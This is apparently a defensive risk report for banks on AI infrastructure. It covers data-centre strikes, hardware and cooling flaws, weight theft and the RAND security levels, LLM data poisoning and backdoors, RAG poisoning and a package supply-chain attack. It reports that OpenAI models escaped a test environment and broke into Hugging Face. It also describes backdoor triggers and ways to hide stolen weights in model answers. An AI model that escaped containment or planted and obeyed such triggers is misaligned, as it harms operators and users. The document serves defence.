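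On 21 July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, found no independent confirmation. Amazon's Bahrain region had already been down for months, so the claim does little to explain the outage.

Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that AWS announced the final losses on 15 September. AWS could not restore data and resources held only in the first UAE zone to fail, or anything held only in the Bahrain region. Most customers in both places had already moved, using backups or data they could still reach. AWS did not say how many customers had permanently lost data or whether any of them were banks.

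Some customers had warning well before September. The database company MongoDB, which runs its service on AWS, told its customers on 6 May that there was no way to recover data held only in Bahrain, according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). A bank in that position should probably treat the data as lost and start rebuilding it from other records, rather than wait for the cloud company to say whether it can be recovered.

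More than six months after the first strike, over 130 computing services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, and AWS had restored five in each country, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. The DynamoDB fault of October 2025 affected far more customers around the world but was over within a day, so a plan based on it would assume that the supplier always restores service.

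### Why availability zones did not protect customers

According to Chan's *Iran's revenge* (2026), AWS keeps the zones of a region within 100 km of one another so that data can pass between them quickly. The zones are far enough apart that a fire or a local power cut would affect only one. That distance would not protect them from Iran, which fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE, by the Hindustan Times' count. The sites' guards, fences and cameras are designed to stop intruders, not air attacks.

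The multi-zone design worked for the first seventeen hours. AWS told customers on 1 March that applications running across several zones were unaffected. Its storage service, S3, continued to work normally because AWS had built it to survive the loss of an entire zone. When a second zone failed, S3 began returning errors for many attempts to store or retrieve data.

The third zone still had power and customers' existing machines there kept running, but nobody could start new ones anywhere in the region. Some of the third zone's services depended on the damaged zones, and the web console that customers use to manage their systems failed. Before the second zone went down, customers crowding into the remaining two had already faced delays in getting machines. By September, AWS was listing the third zone as affected too, according to the notice in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*.

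The weakness is the assumption that zones fail independently. Suppose, using invented figures, that each zone has a 1% chance of a long outage in any year. If the outages were independent, two particular zones would both suffer one in only 0.01% of years. If there is also a 2% yearly chance of a war in which each zone separately has a 50% chance of a direct hit, the chance of losing both rises to about 0.5%. That is roughly fifty times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the war. The same reasoning applies to a flood, a regional blackout or an intruder in the control plane. A third zone in the same region helps less than buyers might expect for the cost, because the same event can reach it.

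AWS gave customers more cautious advice as the damage grew. On 1 March it recommended using other zones and mentioned other regions as an alternative. By the afternoon of 2 March it was telling them to recover from remote backups in another region, ideally in Europe. Customers were responsible for making those backups, and the design of a second-region fallback belongs in the resilience plan.

### Permission to move data abroad

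AWS's advice to move to another region raised a legal problem for UAE banks. The UAE normally requires them to keep sensitive customer data in the country, partly so that its authorities keep control of it. AWS had no second region there, so a bank using AWS could not follow both the rule and the advice.

The central bank responded by temporarily relaxing the rule. Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026), citing The Banker, reported on 10 March that the central bank had issued short-term "no-objection" certificates allowing banks to move some data offshore. Unlock Blockchain, citing unnamed bank executives, reported that the central bank was approving disaster-recovery systems outside the country case by case, with no preferred destination and no permanent change of policy. Semafor found no similar relaxation elsewhere in the Gulf at the time.

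Christian argues that data-location rules forced customers to choose between prolonged downtime and breaking the law. That probably describes the first days well, though he names no firm that stayed offline for this reason. The certificates permitting data to be moved also could not help a bank whose only copy was in a building without power, because the bank could not read the data to move it. A bank under such rules would do better to ask its supervisor in peacetime for permission to keep an encrypted copy abroad, or at least for a written procedure that allows one at short notice.

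The UAE's central bank has since tightened its general rules on outages and business continuity, according to *UAE Central Bank Redraws Operational Risk Management Rules for Financial Sector* (Rasheed, 2026). The temporary permission does not settle whether a government should keep financial data at home. Doing so avoids some foreign interference, but it means one war can destroy every copy. For a small country with few cloud sites, losing every copy may now be the greater danger.

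### Attacks over a network that have already happened

Attackers can try to block access to a data centre remotely with a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which thousands of hijacked devices send traffic to one address until genuine requests cannot get through. On 24 October 2025, such an attack on a single address in Australia reached 15.7 terabits per second, which Microsoft called the largest it had seen in its cloud. The traffic came from more than 500,000 internet addresses, many of them belonging to hijacked home routers and cameras. Microsoft's filters removed the traffic, and the company reported no interruption to customers.

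The defence is to filter traffic across many sites before it reaches the data centre. Almost no bank has enough network capacity to do this alone. Filtering can also go wrong. In July 2024, Microsoft said an error in its defences had amplified an attack and contributed to an outage lasting several hours.

A much smaller flood of requests can overwhelm a language model. Each answer may occupy an expensive chip for several seconds, so a modest number of valid-looking requests can fill the queue without triggering traffic-volume alarms. Limits on each account help, as does capacity the provider reserves for the bank.

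Other attackers target the hardware that administrators use to manage servers. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the main circuit board with its own network connection. Administrators use it to restart a machine or reinstall its software remotely, even when the server is switched off. An intruder who controls it can control the server in ways that the operating system cannot detect or override.

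In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI software that runs on the management controllers in several manufacturers' servers. Anyone who could reach the controller over the network could bypass the login. Eclypsium warned that an attacker could then install malicious software, make the server restart endlessly or damage its components. Eclypsium sells protection for this kind of hardware, but AMI gave the flaw the maximum severity score and issued a fix. In June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added it to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It was the first flaw in this type of controller to be listed.

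The agency did not identify the attackers or victims, so the physical damage that Eclypsium described remains possible but unrecorded. Operators can reduce the risk by putting the controllers on a separate network, cut off from the internet and ordinary office computers. Updating them is slower than patching ordinary software, because each server manufacturer has to adapt AMI's fix to its own products. After a break-in, wiping the disks and reinstalling the operating system may leave an intruder inside the controller. A bank that rebuilds on supposedly clean machines therefore needs evidence that someone has checked the controllers too.

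### Weaknesses that researchers have demonstrated

Building-control systems were once isolated, but owners have connected many of them to office networks or the internet so that contractors can maintain them remotely. In 2025, the security company Claroty examined building-management devices at about 500 organisations and found that three-quarters of the organisations had devices with flaws that attackers had already exploited somewhere. The sample covered many kinds of building, so the share among data centres could be lower.

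In July 2025, researchers at Nozomi Networks reported 13 flaws in the Niagara Framework, software by the Honeywell company Tridium that connects cooling, lighting, energy and security equipment from different makers. An attacker already on the building's network could combine two of the flaws to take full control of a Niagara device, but only if someone had configured the system without encryption. Tridium has released fixes.

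Nozomi did this work as research and reported no real attack using the flaws. But an intruder with that level of control could plausibly stop pumps, close valves or raise the target temperature, and might also show staff false readings while the data hall heated up. Encryption and a separate network make a break-in harder. If one succeeds, temperature alarms that bypass the control system and staff who have practised running the cooling plant by hand can limit the damage.

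Shared AI accelerators create another weakness. Cloud companies often run customers' software in containers, which are meant to keep programs on the same machine apart. In July 2025, the security company Wiz described a flaw in the Nvidia software that gives containers access to accelerators. A malicious container could escape, take over the host machine, and read or alter the data and models of other customers on it. Nvidia fixed the flaw, and Wiz advised against relying on containers as the only barrier. Virtual machines separate customers more strongly and can serve as a second barrier.

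In 2025, University of Toronto researchers showed that a program could change values stored in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 accelerator by rapidly and repeatedly accessing neighbouring parts of that memory. In the worst case, their attack, GPUHammer, cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by changing a single bit. The attacker's program had to run on the same accelerator as the victim's, which many cloud services do not allow. The researchers saw no such errors on the A100, a data-centre chip with a different kind of memory. Nvidia recommended turning on error correction, which slowed models on the A6000 by up to 10%.

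A bank that rents accelerators can ask the provider whether other customers share them, how customers' workloads are kept separate, and whether error correction is on. Renting whole machines costs more but removes most of the risk from other customers. The extra cost may be worth paying for fraud screening, because a model that suddenly gives nonsense scores could block thousands of legitimate payments before anyone stopped it.

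### What a cooling failure does to a financial firm

An accident near Chicago suggests what a successful attack on cooling would do. On the evening of 27 November 2025, the cooling failed at a CyrusOne data centre where CME Group, the largest US derivatives exchange, runs its trading systems. Trading in futures and options on shares, government bonds, oil and other assets stopped for more than ten hours. Brokers around the world lost prices they use to value and hedge their positions. Trading is thin on Thanksgiving night, so the same failure on a busy day could have done far more harm.

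CyrusOne traced the failure to staff and contractors who had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. CME had a backup data centre near New York but decided not to switch to it, because the first information wrongly suggested a short outage. The decision was reasonable given that information, because switching an exchange is risky. Every trading firm has to reconnect, and the records of orders must match.

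On 14 October 2023, a contractor working on a planned upgrade at an Equinix data centre in Singapore mistakenly sent a signal that closed the valves of the chilled-water tanks. The halls overheated, and DBS and Citibank lost services until the next morning. Both banks activated their backup sites, but a network misconfiguration delayed recovery at DBS and connection problems delayed it at Citibank. The government told Parliament that customers could not complete about 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions. The Monetary Authority of Singapore limits unplanned downtime for a bank's critical systems to four hours a year.

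The contractor's mistake was one wrong command to a set of valves. An intruder in a building-control system could send the same command at the busiest hour, and send it again after staff had reopened the valves. Staff would also have to work out whether they could trust their screens before restarting anything. That would make a decision like CME's harder, because the forecast of a short outage might be based on readings the attacker had falsified.

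## Theft of model weights and the levels of protection against it

An intruder who copies a model's weights leaves every service running, so the AI provider may not notice for months, if at all. A cooling failure, by contrast, is obvious within minutes. Once the provider discovers the theft, it can close the security gap that the thief used, but it cannot cancel the stolen weights as it could a stolen password, so the thief still has a working model.

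### Who would steal weights, and what a bank would lose

Weights are worth stealing because a leading model costs far more to train than to run, and a thief pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. At the time, running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

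A state might steal model weights to catch up with a rival's research, a criminal group might steal them to get a model that never refuses, and an employee might sell a copy to either. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make less well-funded attackers more capable too. Competitors can also imitate a model by training their own on its answers, but this does not give them the original model's weights.

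If someone stole a general-purpose model that a bank relies on, the bank's service would carry on as before, but the thief could misuse the model in private. Providers train some safeguards into a model and add others around it, such as software that screens requests and staff who suspend accounts. A thief can run the model without the screening and retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests, then use it against banks without the provider seeing. As with a stolen fraud model, the thief could also use it to practise fooling the bank's own system.

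Theft of a model that a bank has tuned on its own data may also expose that data. Language models can memorise passages of their training text, especially repeated ones. If a bank trained a model on 200,000 customer complaints to draft better replies, a thief with unlimited attempts might recover account numbers or details of someone's debts. The bank can avoid much of this risk by removing identifying details before training, or by keeping the records in a database that the model searches when it answers, so that the weights never contain them. A bank that only sends questions to a provider's standard model does not face this risk unless the provider trains on those questions.

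### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It then defined five security levels, each based on the type of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
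| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, a log of every copy, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
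| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level describes an outcome, and the measures listed for it are the experts' estimate of what achieving it requires. A provider could adopt every SL3 measure and still lose its weights to a criminal group through a forgotten copy on a badly protected server. The estimates are also less reliable for the higher levels. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A provider's claim to have reached SL4 therefore needs more evidence than a claim of SL2.

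The scale also covers only theft. A provider at SL4 could still suffer a long outage, and at SL5 preventing theft conflicts with keeping the service available, because RAND's measures put security first. For example, they would bar engineers from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to diagnose an urgent fault.

### The 2026 draft standard for SL5

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

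The draft starts with a network that has no outside connection. The network may join several sites, but traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one does not expose it. Staff work in hardened rooms without wireless devices or video calls. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether even these measures would secure a long-distance link against a state. They also leave open how to provide backups for encryption devices that block all traffic when they fail. Without a backup, a broken device could cause an outage.

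Isolation can fail because of a single permitted connection. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the environment's only permitted connection was to an internal server for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to reach the internet.

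Inside the isolated network, the draft puts every system that handles the weights into a smaller "weight enclave", which has to fit within one building. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed can run there. Researchers cannot write and run code interactively, so even a one-line change has to wait for approval. Large amounts of data have to be moved between enclaves on encrypted disks, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

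The weights also need protection from the machines that run them. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted until it is inside a protected part of a processor, where even the machine's administrator cannot read it. Before sending the weights, their owner can request an attestation from the chip, which is a signed proof of the chip's identity and the software it has started.

Current chips do this only in part. In Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation depends on a protected area of the accompanying CPU, and manufacturers' security claims exclude physical attacks. An intruder might also combine several permitted operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip check the order of operations, or allowing only verified combinations of operations, but are unsure whether either would work for normal training and use. AI companies would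 have to agree on the chip features with manufacturers years before delivery.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next strategic step, though the technology was not ready for production use in mid-2024. It still ranked fourth among the most important priorities in a later survey of more than 20 experts, reported in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Banks can already benefit from commercial versions, which make it harder for a cloud company's staff to read a bank's data. These versions offer little protection against an attacker who takes over software authorised to use the weights, and they do nothing to keep a service running.

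Staff vetting has five tiers. Only people in the top tier may enter the most sensitive rooms unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. The company screens them again every 13 months and restricts the jobs they can take after leaving. People in the middle tiers must report foreign contacts or travel. These rules are a heavy burden for a company that competes for scarce researchers. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be thorough enough without government help, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit the monitoring they want.

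Supply-chain checks add further delay. Buyers inspect critical hardware for tampering, sometimes with X-rays, and test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. Data from outside is held in a separate area for screening, although no current method reliably detects material designed by a skilled attacker to mislead a model.

For banks, the main limitation of this design is that it cannot serve outside customers. It protects models that an AI company trains and uses internally, mainly to automate its own research. If the company also sells the same model over the internet, it needs another copy on a system with an outside connection, and a thief would probably target that copy. RAND makes the same exception for models in commercial use in its SL5 measures and calls for more research on protecting them.

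### How long it takes to send a model out

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that an engineer can pass on a training method in a short conversation. A large model, however, is a file of a terabyte or more, so the draft standard slows theft by limiting how fast data can leave an enclave. Hardware enforces the limit, so it still holds after an intruder has taken over the software.

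Suppose that a model has a trillion weights and stores each in one byte, or eight bits. The file is then 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits a second, sending it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. At 1 megabit a second it takes 93 days, which gives the provider much longer to notice. The same calculation for smaller files, with illustrative sizes, is less reassuring:

| What the thief sends | Size in bits | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
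|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, a trillion one-byte weights | 8 trillion | 22 hours | 93 days |
| Mid-sized model, 8 billion one-byte weights | 64 billion | 11 minutes | 18 hours |
| A bank's adapter, 50 million two-byte weights | 800 million | 8 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Small fraud model, 10 megabytes | 80 million | Under a second | 80 seconds |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that stores only the changes from tuning. If the underlying model is public, a thief needs only the adapter to reproduce the bank's version. Because adapters are so small, a limit that protects the provider's model for three months would protect the bank's tuning for minutes. For small models and adapters, the bank has to rely on encryption, tight access control and keeping customer data out of the weights.

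RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about whether these limits would barely affect legitimate use or cripple it. The effect depends largely on what the model produces. If each user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 240,000 bits, a 1-megabit connection could serve 360,000 users, assuming that demand is even throughout the day. Adding one 1.5-megabyte image per user cuts that to about 7,000, and half an hour of speech cuts it to about 350. A tight limit could therefore be workable for a service that summarises fraud cases, but not for a large bank's voice assistant.

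### What compression does to the calculation

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026) tested how far the weights could be compressed. Companies that compress a model for everyday use need it to run quickly afterwards, but a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with more training.

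Their method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short list of patterns. It then approximates the remaining error in the same way, up to a few times. They reduced Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 and retrained it on a billion tokens (pieces of words). Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

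The paper calls this sixteenfold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. The trillion-weight model already uses 8 bits per weight, so compressing it to 1.15 would shrink it only about sevenfold. That would cut the transfer from 93 days to 13, compared with about six for sixteenfold compression. To get back to 93 days, the provider would have to lower the limit to about 0.14 megabits a second, enough for about 52,000 of the text users above.

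The result may not carry over to leading models. Qwen2-7B, the larger of the two models the researchers retrained and tested this way, saw its score fall from 70.5% to 65.5% at 3 bits per weight and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. They retrained it on only 50 million tokens, which may explain part of the loss. Their suggestion that attackers could reach hundredfold compression or more rests largely on Llama-3-70B. For that model, they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals but did not fully test its abilities.

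Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft from a public service would take. They assumed that the intruder already controls the server and can read the unencrypted weights, but has to hide them inside the model's answers to fake accounts. The time in days is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the model's size in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits sent to each account per day, N is the number of fake accounts, and s is the share of each answer that can hide stolen data. For a model of 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, 200,000 accounts receiving text only and a hidden share of one-tenth, the theft would take 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. With one image a day for each account as well, the times fall to 118 days and less than four.

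If the provider has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, compression raises the text-only thief's chance of success from about 0.2% to 83%. That detection rate is a guess. At 1% a day, the chance with compression would be only 15%, so better monitoring could undo much of the thief's gain. The 32-fold figure is also optimistic for the thief, because the small Qwen model fell to 48.4% at roughly that level.

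The researchers tried three defences. Retraining a model to make it harder to compress raised the thief's cost by only 3% to 10%. Another defence repeatedly rearranged the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together, but the researchers found a way to realign a layer with little computation. The most promising was a hidden watermark recording where and when the provider deployed each copy. It took a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and survived further training, though the researchers did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark could help a provider work out which copy leaked and which customers to warn, but it cannot stop a theft.

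### Known leaks and what providers promise

By RAND's count in 2024, the weights of a leading model had escaped their developer's control for good once, or perhaps twice. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA online after the company had shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024, Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked, and its chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Both leaks involved copies that the developer had given to others, so a bank that runs a provider's closed model on its own machines should expect questions about its own security.

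No theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed as of early December 2026. The Hugging Face breach exposed internal datasets and credentials. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has happened, because several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

AI companies' promises about security are mostly voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and Anthropic's is among the more detailed. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Anthropic's measures, which are meant to prevent theft as well as misuse. "AI Safety Level 3" is the company's own label and is not the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with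 SL4 across the industry once models can, for example, automate the work of top research teams. The company says it cannot commit to this unconditionally if its competitors do not.

In its public safety roadmap, Anthropic aims for strong protection against "most attackers" but says it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future ones. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built a prototype, without matching physical security, to measure how much such networks would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. This is progress, but a bank should not treat it as a claim to have reached SL4 or SL5.

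### What to ask a provider

A bank will get more useful answers by asking about the system that serves it than about the company's security in general.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which attackers should your defences stop, and who has checked? | A RAND level or equivalent for the system the bank uses, with an outside assessor's report |
| Where is every copy of the weights, and who can read them? | An inventory that includes cloud partners' copies, the number of people with access, and the date of the last review |
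| How long would it take to send out a compressed copy? | The hardware limit, the calculation, and the result of an exercise in which testers tried to smuggle out a large file |
| Does confidential computing protect our data and tuned weights? | The chip model and settings, attestations that the bank can verify itself, and a list of excluded attacks |
| Who holds the keys to our tuned model, and what happens when we leave? | Key records, separate storage, and proof of deletion that covers backups |
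| When would you tell us about a theft? | A contract clause with a deadline that also covers suspected theft and theft from a subcontractor |

The last answer belongs in the contract even if the provider already takes theft seriously. Anthropic's proposed framework for AI law (2026) classes unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, but that definition alone does not entitle a bank to be notified.

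Providers have good reason to withhold some details of their defences, since a full description would help attackers. A reasonable starting point is the section on notable security controls in Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026. Beyond that, a bank can ask to read documents under a confidentiality agreement or accept a letter from an independent assessor. Such letters will vary in quality for now, because methods for auditing AI companies are still undeveloped. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted rank these methods among the most important work to be done, although several of the study's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits. If a provider offers neither documents nor a letter, the bank can still use the provider's standard model for work that involves no customer data, and keep any tuned model on machines that the bank controls.

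## Tampering with training data, stored data and AI software

An intruder who alters a model's weights, or the data and software around them, can make the model give wrong answers while every monitor shows normal service. Theft of the weights does not have this effect, because copying them leaves the original unchanged.

Suppose a bank's fraud model has learned to approve any payment to an online ticket seller whose amount ends in 37 pence. The model still returns its scores in time and catches other fraud. Criminals send 100 such payments a day, averaging £80, among the bank's two million others. The approval rate moves by at most 0.005 percentage points, too little for a dashboard to flag, and the bank loses £8,000 a day. If six weeks pass before an analyst can see a pattern in cardholders' complaints, the loss is £336,000.

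Unlike an outage, tampering can go unnoticed for so long that even the bank's recent backups contain the same fault.

### Training and fine-tuning data

Data poisoning means planting material in the data that a model learns from, or searches when it answers, so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. A fraud model learns from past payments that the bank has labelled fraudulent or genuine, mostly based on whether the cardholder complained. Someone who can change those labels can teach the model that a suspicious pattern is harmless. Language models learn largely from public web pages, where anyone can publish. If the planted material makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in its input, the result is called a backdoor.

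Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which for a large model could mean millions of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document started as ordinary prose, continued with a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and ended in random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

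The team measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. Text was visibly damaged when perplexity rose by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were too few for the backdoor to work. The backdoor worked about as well in the largest models as in the smallest, even though the largest were trained on over 20 times as much clean text and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

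The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. When a bank fine-tunes a model on its own records, using a large number of them therefore does not protect it from poisoning.

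The main result is limited because the backdoor produced only gibberish, a nuisance that users notice, and because the 72 models had not gone through post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training set, rather than writing enough of it.

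Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard it is to poison pretraining data by posting comments on other people's websites. They simulated the comments on saved pages. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data, which automated posting could do.

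In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor can do real harm. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on poisoned text, put them through clean post-training and turned them into agents that type commands on a computer. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, which was meant to make the agent issue a command to download and run a program from the attacker's address. The largest model issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. It never issued the command on a standard set of clean prompts, and its scores on ordinary ability tests matched those of an unpoisoned model.

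That result required poisoned documents making up 0.1% of the training text, or about half a million documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a rarer trigger, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts. At the inclusion rate for comments, an attacker would have to target nearly two million pages to get 2,500 documents into the training data, and almost 400 million to get half a million in. The 250-document figure should not be taken as the number needed to create a backdoor that runs commands.

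The findings of the two 2026 studies also differ on the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor through post-training, while Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one company over another, found that larger models kept less. A preference may be easier to train away than a backdoor with a secret trigger, because clean examples touch on the preference but never include the trigger. Both teams tested only models far smaller than the leading ones.

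A bank cannot inspect the training data of a language model it buys, but it can restrict what the model can do, which Hu and colleagues consider more practical than relying on clean data. An agent is safer, whatever the trigger is, if it has few permissions, can run only commands on an approved list and needs a person to confirm risky ones. These limits do not help when the harmful output is a plausible sentence or a low fraud score.

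The bank has more control over a fraud model it trains itself. It can limit who may change labels and wait for disputes to arrive before training on new payments. It can also train a second copy without the newest batch of data and examine the payments the two copies disagree on. If these cluster around one kind of merchant or amount, someone should check the batch before the new model is used.

### Document stores

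Many firms connect a language model to a store of their own documents, such as lending policies or sanctions procedures. When an employee asks a question, software finds the most relevant passages and the model writes its answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker does not need access to the model to tamper with its answers. Adding a document to the store, such as a supplier's manual or a page on the staff wiki, might be enough.

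*PoisonedRAG* (2024), which drew attention to the problem, showed that planting five texts per question in a store of nearly 2.7 million produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that this attack works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. It also presents a newer attack that got past four advanced defences.

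*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, tested a store that more closely resembles a bank's rulebook. The store held the UK's official guidance on building regulations, and the 150 test questions covered facts such as the required width of an escape stair. Yingyan He registered the hypotheses and scoring rules before the first attack. An attack succeeded only if the answer gave the planted value and none of the correct ones.

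With five planted passages per question, 33 of the 150 answers (22%) changed. Accuracy on answered questions fell by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3, so a reader could not have recognised the wrong answers by their tone. The 22% success rate is far below *PoisonedRAG*'s 97%, though the two studies used different systems and scoring rules. It is still high for a rulebook, because a bank employee who asked what size of payment needs a second approval might get a false limit with a convincing reference.

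The thesis also shows why a defence's success rate can mislead. One defence checked the model's sentences against the passages it cited. Every setup that included this check stopped most attacks by refusing to answer 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and the check lowered accuracy on a clean store by up to 74 points. Another defence passed on text only from documents on an approved list, and caused no measurable loss of accuracy in the main setup. A bank comparing products should therefore ask for the refusal rate and the accuracy on clean documents as well as the share of attacks stopped.

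Even the approved list did not keep out all unlisted text, because the software also built a graph of the people, things and rules in the documents, with a short description of each that did not record its source. In He's tests, when a genuine amendment was left off the list, its wording still reached the model through these descriptions in 14 of 16 measurable cases. Planted text could reach the model the same way. It is safer to check each document before the software indexes it, with a named person approving each addition and a log of who approved it.

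Software can also look for planted documents by checking how similar retrieved documents are to one another. *GuardRAG* (2026) groups the retrieved passages by meaning and removes suspicious groups. This method is weaker when the search retrieves only a few planted documents, and it may remove genuine documents that agree closely, such as several versions of one bank policy.

### Model files and software packages

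Programmers often download models and the software that runs them from public repositories. Some older model formats can contain code that runs as soon as someone opens the file. Newer formats such as safetensors store only numbers, but those numbers may still contain a backdoor. Datasets can also be dangerous, like the malicious one in the Hugging Face intrusion.

Attackers can compromise a package even when its developers are honest. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source package that connects applications to models from many AI providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python software. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to Trivy, a security scanner that had been compromised five days earlier. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, LiteLLM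 ran Trivy in its release process, and the attackers probably used it to obtain the credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

The malicious versions searched each machine for secrets and sent them to the attackers. These secrets included cloud credentials, server keys, keys to AI providers' services and database passwords, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* on Mozilla.ai's blog. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a total of more than 119,000 downloads of these versions. One company's automated systems can account for many downloads, so the number of victims is unknown.

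Accounts differ on how long the versions were available. *Security Townhall Updates*, written by Dholakia and Jaff for LiteLLM, gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI measured 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The longer figure fits the number of downloads better, because LiteLLM's usual rate of 15 to 20 million installations a week would produce at most about 80,000 in 40 minutes.

One confirmed victim was Mercor, which supplies human experts' work to AI companies. It told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. After an investigation, Mercor (2026) reported that the attack had exposed sensitive information about a "very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that the effect on customers' information was also very limited. Mercor did not report any altered data. But companies that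 help produce training data are obvious targets for attackers who want to tamper with it, and a bank's map of its own suppliers would not normally include them.

According to the company's notice, quoted in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected. The image specified exact versions of the packages it needed, whereas PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations at the time took the latest version.

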